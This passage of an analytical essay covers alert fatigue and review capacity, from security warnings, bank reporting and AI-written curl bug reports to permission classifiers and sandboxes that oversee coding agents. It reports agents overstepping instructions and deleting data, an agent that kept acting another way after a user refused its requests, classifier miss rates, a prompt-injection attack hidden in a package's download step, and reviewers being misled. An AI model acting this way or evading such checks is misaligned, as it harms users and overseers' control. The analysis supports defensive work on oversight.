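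The effect was large, but the test lasted minutes, and people might eventually drag or type out of habit too. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, used the same task and varied how often the prompt appeared. When it appeared more often, the share of people who noticed the change immediately fell to a third.

People who notice the line showing that a request is suspicious may still make a poor choice. In another of the 2013 experiments, people reviewing online games saw what looked like a request to install Microsoft software, but for some of them the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft". The best prompt designs cut installations of the suspicious software by up to half. In one group, 96 people had to type the false name to install the software. Of these, 31 installed it, and 23 of the 31 could later pick the false name from a list. In pilot tests, people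 who installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A prompt can also reduce dangerous approvals just by being a nuisance, in which case people approve fewer harmless requests too. A further experiment checked for this with a game that asked either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer.

| Prompt design | Approved the cookie | Approved access to all files |
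|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 51% |
| Yellow text on black | 62% | 38% |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 36% | 27% |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | 24% | 19% |
| Highlight and gradual reveal | 44% | 32% |
| Highlight and mouse drag | 49% | 30% |
| Typing out the permission | 23% | 7% |

Lengthening the delay from five seconds to ten reduced harmless approvals at least as much as dangerous ones, so the extra wait discouraged people without helping them choose. Dragging the mouse seems to have helped more, because people approved nearly as many requests for cookies as with the ordinary prompt but far fewer requests for all their files. Yellow text produced the largest gap between harmless and dangerous approvals, though it had hardly helped people who had already seen the prompt many times. For each new design, fewer than 40 people saw each request, so these comparisons are only suggestive.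 Typing was the only design that clearly beat the ordinary prompt, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they had approved.

Extra clicks seem to delay people without improving their decisions. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software and Firefox required one, yet people clicked past Chrome's warning more often. In Firefox, 85% of people who reached the last step of a certificate warning completed that step. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

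A warning seems more useful when its main text gives the reason for it. Chrome's warnings did this, and its users responded differently to different certificate errors. Firefox didn't show the reason until the last step, and its users responded to most errors in much the same way. A link to more information is a poor substitute, since Chrome users clicked it on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

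### Login approvals and number matching

Many organisations have employees confirm each login by tapping "approve" on a phone. Repeated requests have led some people to accept a fraudulent one. Some may do so out of habit, but others may doubt the request and approve it anyway to stop the interruptions.

Microsoft and other companies responded by adopting number matching. The login screen displays a number, and the person has to enter it on her phone to approve the login. If someone else started the login, she doesn't see the number, so she can't approve by reflex.

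Number matching forces attention, much as typing out a publisher's name does, but users could copy the false publisher's name from the screen. Number matching depends on the fraudulent request lacking something that a genuine one has. Most permission requests, including those from coding agents, don't differ in this way. Number matching also slightly delays every genuine login, and it doesn't protect someone who wrongly believes that a fraudulent login is genuine.

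## Reporting systems in which senders are penalised for silence

The number of alerts a reviewer gets depends partly on the consequences senders face. Some security analysts reported almost anything suspicious because a missed attack could bring a fine, whereas a needless report had few consequences for them. Banks that report suspected money laundering and platforms that report child abuse images are in a similar position.

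### Why a heavier fine can make reports less useful

US banks must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. The reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes network, which passes them to investigators. The government can fine a bank for failing to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how these one-sided penalties affect the reports.

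In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a money transfer. Monitoring gives it a private signal, high or low, that is usually right. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which takes some staff time. The report can't convey how strong the bank's suspicion was, so the government sees only that a report exists. Investigation is expensive, and the government puts effort into each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

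A bank with a low signal stays silent only if filing costs at least as much as the fine it expects:

$$c \ge \beta_0 \, I_0 \, F$$

Here *c* is the cost of filing, *β*₀ is the chance that a low-signal transfer is laundering, *I*₀ is the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer, and *F* is the fine. If *F* is high enough, the bank reports every transfer, so its reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate.

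Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 90 of the laundering transfers and 990 of the innocent ones. Suppose that if the bank reports only the transfers with a high signal, the government finds it worthwhile to learn the truth in half of those cases.

| | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
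| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Transfers the government gets to the truth about | about 600 | 600 |
| Laundering it uncovers | 45 | 6 |

The government would also uncover six cases if the bank reported nothing, and the bank would save the cost of 10,000 reports.

If a report costs $50, this bank starts reporting everything once the fine for a missed case passes about $6.6 million. If monitoring costs $1 a transfer, the bank would save money by not monitoring at all when the fine is below about $106,000. Takáts lists real fines of $24 million to $50 million, but regulators imposed them for poor reporting procedures, so they aren't comparable with a fine for one missed case.

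Takáts also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder and is more likely to discover what a bank failed to report. The bank's expected penalty therefore rises even if the fine stays the same. For this reason, he thinks the United States may have been wrong to increase fines after the attacks of September 2001.

His main remedies are lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks pay for diluting other reports with weak ones, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. He also warns that technology is likely to make reports cheaper, which has the opposite effect to a fee.

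The result depends heavily on the assumption that a report contains only the label "suspicious". Real reports include details, and investigators can search them by name. A weak report does much less harm when investigators search a database for a known suspect than when they have to read through a queue.

### Millions of bank reports a year

Takáts found that US reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Fines also rose, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. This fits his model, but a few years of national totals can't rule out other causes, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities.

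The volume is now far higher. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million suspicious activity reports for fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for 2025 but reports it as an 8% increase from the year before, so the two counts evidently use different methods.

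Investigators do use the reports. According to RegReport (2024), 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal 2023 were directly linked to suspicious activity reports or to banks' reports of large cash transactions. The reports therefore still carry information, unlike those in the extreme case of Takáts's model. But this figure doesn't show what share of the reports anyone uses. As the database grows, investigators may find relevant reports for more of their cases while leaving a larger share of the reports unread.

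Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can also help. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which stronger incentives improve reporting up to a certain point, which the Italian banks may not have reached.

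In October 2025 FinCEN and the US banking regulators issued guidance that made it slightly easier for banks not to report. A bank need not report a transaction merely because the amount is close to $10,000, the threshold for reporting cash, and it need not write down its reasons for not filing. Documenting every such decision may take almost as much work as filing a report. The guidance didn't introduce a fee or change the basic asymmetry in fines. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN credited deregulation with $10 billion in savings in fiscal 2025, but savings don't show whether the remaining reports are more useful.

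### Child-exploitation reports that police cannot rank

US law also requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC staff try to locate the user and then send the report to the relevant police force.

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) examines this system through dozens of interviews with technology companies, police and NCMEC. The tipline leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders, but police can't accurately decide which reports to investigate first. HSToday's *Stanford report calls for overhaul of online child exploitation reporting system* adds that police often receive more reports than they can handle, and that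 many reports lack necessary detail.

The reports lack detail partly because the law penalises a platform that knowingly fails to report, but mostly leaves the platform to decide what a report contains. A platform can meet its obligation with a report that police can barely use, and it gains no legal protection by paying engineers to fill in more fields. This problem differs from the one in Takáts's model because the reported material may well be illegal, but police can't tell which user is most likely to be abusing a child.

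Information about the user's identity and location matters most for getting a report to the right police force. Two yes-or-no fields can also make a large difference. The first records whether a platform employee viewed the file. Leaving it blank can delay an investigation, because some US courts require a warrant before the authorities open a file that nobody at the platform has viewed. The second marks an image as a likely meme, which people may be sharing as a joke or in outrage. Without that mark, the report may look much like one about an active abuser.

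Larger fines for failing to report would not get these fields filled in. Congress raised those fines in 2024 but didn't make detailed reports compulsory. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) nevertheless described several improvements to the system within months of the study.

### AI-written bug reports and the curl project

Rewarding true reports can have a similar effect to fining silence if senders lose nothing by making false ones. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project began paying people for reporting security flaws (vulnerabilities) that its maintainers confirmed.

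Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and is still a lead developer, wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) that the project had received 477 reports by October 2024. A year later, he wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that three or four reports were arriving each week. The security team had seven experienced maintainers, who took anywhere from hours to several days to assess a report.

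People had also begun sending reports written by language models. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none of the bugs was a vulnerability.

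Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts. Public ridicule helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its payments on 31 January.

The fabricated reports had practically disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports kept rising. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good. The table uses his figures and those in ITPro's article and Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*.

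| Period | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% | 19% |
| 16 hours in January 2026 | 7 | None | Some |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% | About 30% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

Ending the payments may have deterred some people, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the improvement. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg credited better AI tools, and maintainers of other projects reported the same change.

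### When the reports are good

Better reports gave curl's maintainers more work. The maintainers can close an invented report once they have checked it, but for a real vulnerability they also have to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. In May 2026, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on them. His weekly email of 18 May 2026 mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as the project had received over two months in 2024.

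According to his weekly email of 24 October 2026, the project received about ten reports a day for several days that month. If each had taken only four hours to assess, the project would have needed five people working full time for assessment alone. This overload doesn't depend on habituation or distrust, and more accurate reports would make it worse.

The maintainers couldn't ignore reports that came from AI. One release in 2026 fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the code since 2001, and people had found some of the 18 with AI, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. In May Stenberg said the most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023, but the AI company Anthropic later found another, according to his weekly email of 14 November 2026.

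*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity problems publicly. The curl team had handled these in private so that attackers wouldn't learn of a flaw before a fix was ready. Public reports allow more people to help, but they give attackers more time. Stenberg accepted this risk for less serious flaws because the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. He also thought it very unlikely that someone would publish a serious flaw by mistake, since reporters almost never understate severity.

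The team also became stricter about what counted as a low-severity vulnerability. AI tools often found combinations of settings that no real application was likely to use. The project couldn't refuse to list a true vulnerability, however minor, because someone could appeal and another body would then list it.

In November, curl received the results of a scan it had requested from Anthropic. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the scan flagged 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified real problems, compared with about 35% of reports up to October 2024. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was lower than before, partly because the team had raised its standard.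 Most of the reports resembled the benign triggers that security analysts complain about, because they correctly described something that didn't need urgent attention.

### Making senders more selective

A filing fee is the most direct way to discourage weak reports, but it could also deter an unpaid volunteer who has found a serious flaw. After an increase in poor code changes written with AI, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, so a weak proposal takes up a place that the contributor could have used for a better one. A similar limit on vulnerability reports would be riskier, because it might delay an urgent one.

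Required evidence is useful when it is hard to fake or helps the reviewer decide. Reporters once had to work hard to produce code that triggered a flaw, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that this now takes "a prompt or two". Such code still proves that something goes wrong and saves maintainers time, but it doesn't show whether a real user would encounter the problem, and maintainers now spend much of their time deciding that. Asking reporters to name a realistic use in which the flaw matters would address that question, as the two yes-or-no fields do for police. More text doesn't help. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of repetitive lines, and he prefers a brief explanation from the human reporter first.

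Senders also need to learn which of their reports were useless. FinCEN publishes advisories and trend analyses, and FinCEN (2024) describes awards for successful cases that made good use of banks' reports. Banks can learn from these what investigators want in general, but not which of their own reports wasted time. curl now labels each public report with its verdict, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone to challenge the verdicts. Each sender can now see how their own report was judged, though it's too early to know whether senders will become more selective.

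A sender's record can help only if the sender can't easily discard it, so bans failed against people who could open new accounts. A bank or an AI company keeps the same identity, so a recipient can compare its past claims with the results and decide how much attention to give its next report. Stenberg, for example, has already said that curl may reconsider taking part in Anthropic's scans if the findings remain so trivial. A company could keep the same kind of record for an AI agent. Without one, an agent whose developers penalised only missed escalations would have reason to ask too often.

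## Approval prompts for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but needed the user's permission to change a file or run most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Before running a program's tests, for example, it displayed the command and waited for the developer to allow or refuse it. Only a few harmless commands, such as one that prints a line of text, ran without a prompt.

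The text of a command can be a poor guide to what it will do. A prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. That study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found problems with user review in 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told them too little to judge the action. (A few reports had both problems.)

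Developers who don't want to answer every prompt have four main alternatives:

| Alternative | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The user names commands that can run without a prompt | A broad rule permits almost anything |
| Sandbox | The operating system confines the agent to certain folders and websites | The agent can still damage or leak whatever is inside the boundary |
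| Skipped prompts | Every action runs | Nobody checks anything |
| Permission classifier | A second AI model allows or blocks each action | It misses some dangerous actions |

Many developers wrote allow-lists so broad that they removed most of the protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written at least one rule. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which allows almost anything, since the agent can write the program itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

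OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, who use its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a settings file that always let Codex start another copy of itself with no restrictions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. A permanent approval produces no further prompts, so counting prompts understates how much these users let through.

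### From sandboxing to a permission classifier

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. It let the agent run commands without asking, as long as they changed files only in the working folder and contacted only approved websites. The agent still had to ask before going outside those limits. Anthropic said the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in its own use.

A sandbox must limit both internet and file access. An agent with free access to the internet could send out a developer's passwords, and one with free access to files could alter the system to escape the sandbox. Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that safety needs fixed limits of this kind as well as prompts and safeguards in the model. But a sandbox won't stop a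 permitted action that the user doesn't want. Anthropic also warns that its command sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools, and that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read.

In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, at first as an option, in which a permission classifier checks the agent's actions in the user's place. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to switching off all prompts but still recommended using it in an isolated environment.

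According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because the developer can review and undo the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

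The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
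|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage increases misses but greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, as in the earlier example of a guard. At the error rates for real actions, about 1% of the actions flagged by the first stage would be dangerous, compared with 17% of those finally blocked. Five out of six blocks would still be false alarms, but they don't take up a person's attention because they go to the agent, which only has to try again.

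The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any dangerous ones that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history.

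Anthropic said that auto mode was a substantial improvement on skipping prompts but arguably worse than checking every action carefully. It doubted that many users checked that carefully, since they approved 93% of prompts. But that figure alone, like doctors' override rates, can't show that people review badly.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). To justify the change, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people stopped a command known to be dangerous, which an approval rate does not measure.

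A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

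The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were ones that only the classifier stopped, and six were ones that only the tester stopped. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

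The classifier alone caught 937 dangerous commands. Adding a human reviewer raised that only to 943, and 110 commands, about one in ten, passed both checks. In practice, adding the reviewer would mean asking a person about every command the classifier allowed.

The testers also refused only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Like the doctor and pharmacist who both approved 38½ tablets, the testers and the classifier weren't independent, probably because some commands looked harmless on both checks.

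Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. The fall looks like fatigue, but testers may also have learned after 50 harmless prompts that danger was rare (the prevalence effect). Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers chose at random when the dangerous prompt would appear. If they didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

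Even early in the session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the failures had little to do with fatigue during the session. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from other work, misunderstood the commands or assumed that commands in a test environment could do little damage. If so, shorter sessions would help only a little. A developer working on her own company's database knows it better and has more to lose, so she might refuse more often. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

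The experiment also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so it measured only half of their performance. And it may have been easier for the classifier than real work. Most of the classifier's misses in the March data came from misreading the user's consent, which is less likely when a dangerous command has nothing to do with the task.

Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product and benefits if customers let it run for longer, so an independent replication would be useful. But only a very large error could account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The experiment strongly supports the narrow conclusion that this classifier stops far more plainly dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts in a test. It doesn't show how the classifier compares with a developer who reads each command carefully.

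### What the other safety tests add

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allowed it to use their data, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

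This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session involves live systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, and no person checked the grades.

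Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught.

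Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the models resisted nearly all of the attacks even with auto mode off and all approval prompts skipped, when the success rate was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160 across the three models. That left auto mode's classifier almost nothing to stop, so the test is weak evidence of how well it works.

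Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that constantly asking people for approval doesn't work. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he objected that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. An agent that runs for hours may make many attempts, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks ordinary, but it runs a second package that steals data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

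Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This would protect the user even if the classifier and the person both missed an attack, but the agent could do less. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions that affect important live systems.

### OpenAI's figures for Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and when it wants to do something outside, a separate agent reviews the request. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

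| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox with no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

The sandbox cut the number of actions needing approval from as many as 10,000 to 720. Manual approval would have interrupted users for all 720, but the automatic reviewer reduced the interruptions to three. Three prompts are few enough for a person to examine properly, but their value depends on how many of the reviewer's 713 approvals were mistakes, which OpenAI doesn't report.

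In separate tests with artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. The first figure is close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but the companies used different cases, so the systems aren't necessarily equally good.

Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, where Auto-review clearly reduced the success rate of prompt injections, from 19% of attempts with no restrictions to 5.8%. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

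OpenAI lists two limits of Auto-review. Testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. Auto-review also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model deliberately hiding its aims could act inside the sandbox or make a request that looked harmless.

### Independent studies of people approving actions

Independent researchers have found people more alert than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance.

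Yan's counts imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with about 54% for the AI reviewer and about 40% for people with rules. More than a third of the actions in Yan's test were excessive, and people saw at most 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. These differences could account for much of the gap between 60% in Yan's test and 13.6% in Anthropic's. Real work is more like Anthropic's test in that dangerous actions are rare.

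The poor result for rules is surprising because they were meant to spare users repeated decisions. Users could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but users approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

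The content of a prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the request can't detect the problem.

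Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, using one of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
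| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information helped but took about twice as long to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. It is less certain that reorganising the same facts helped. After adjustment, the best estimate was a reduction of eight percentage points in harmful approvals, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. Half of the requests were harmful, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading once harmful requests became rare.

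*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, which is sensible if those requests carry most of the risk. Respondents may have overstated their care, and Anthropic's testers did badly even with clearly dangerous commands.

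### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before starting. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of plans. The rejection rate for plans was therefore thirteen times the rate for permission prompts, though the two figures may not cover the same users.

This suggests that the unit of review matters. A plan describes the agent's proposed steps in ordinary language, so the user can compare them with what she wanted. She sees it before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, and one plan may cover dozens of commands. Rejecting a plan also rules out an approach, which refusing a command may not do. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying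 within the limits he had set.

But the rejection rates don't prove that people review plans better than commands. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, and she may reject several drafts of the same plan. Plans may also contain more to object to than commands, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful or have harder tasks. Anthropic didn't measure how many dangerous plans users caught. A fair test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, and compare how often each group stopped it.

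Checking each action can also catch problems that approving a plan misses. After the user approves the plan, the agent may depart from it or come across a malicious instruction. And the user can't tell from a plan to "update the database" that one of the commands will delete a table.

### Reviewing the code after the agent has finished

A developer who lets an agent work without approval prompts can still review the finished code. That review comes too late to prevent a leaked password or a deleted database, but most coding mistakes can be reversed until the code goes into use. Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, which colleagues review before someone merges it into the main code.

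*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, AI tools had a part in about 90% of pull requests.

| Review of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
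|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of care, since reviewers kept up the same amount of detailed review. If the shares are applied to the growth in volume, about four times as many pull requests received no human comment.

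The usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it can't rule out slower damage.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when reviewers approve more changes without comment, because lenient review keeps it high. Reverts count only the faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the whole change. A developer may instead write a correction, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, as one in curl did from 2001 to 2026. Neither measure captures code that works today but is hard to understand or change later. The number of reverts per developer also rose, by 1.4 times, and reverts fell as a share of total output only because output grew faster.

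At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired new faults in AI-written code, or AI may have let developers fix old faults they had never had time for. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code, which is evidence against the first explanation. But the researchers had no records of which files each fix changed, so they couldn't trace a fault to the change that caused it.

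Evidence from other projects is mixed on whether reviewers neglect AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people, although developers merged the agents' work slightly faster. A comment can be a serious objection or a request to fix a typo, so these counts don't measure how many faults reviewers found.

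## Deciding what an AI agent should escalate, and to whom

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Agents can easily produce more work, but the people who review it have no more hours than before, so a company has to decide which of an agent's actions deserve a person's attention.

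One way to decide is to estimate how much loss each minute of review would prevent. Suppose one request has a 1-in-10 chance of causing $1,000 of damage, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100,000. The expected loss is $100 in both cases. If the reviewer would notice the danger half the time, reviewing either request saves $50 on average. But if the first takes two minutes to check and the second takes ten, the first saves $25 a minute and the second only $5. A reviewer with limited time should start with the requests that save the most per minute. (A company that couldn't survive a $100,000 loss would give the second request more weight.)

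### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have studied a version of this problem called learning to defer. An AI system makes most decisions itself and learns from past cases which ones to hand to a person. An older method, rejection learning, hands over the cases in which the AI is least confident. Learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do any better, and defers only if

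$$P(\text{person is right} \mid \text{case}) > P(\text{AI is right} \mid \text{case})$$

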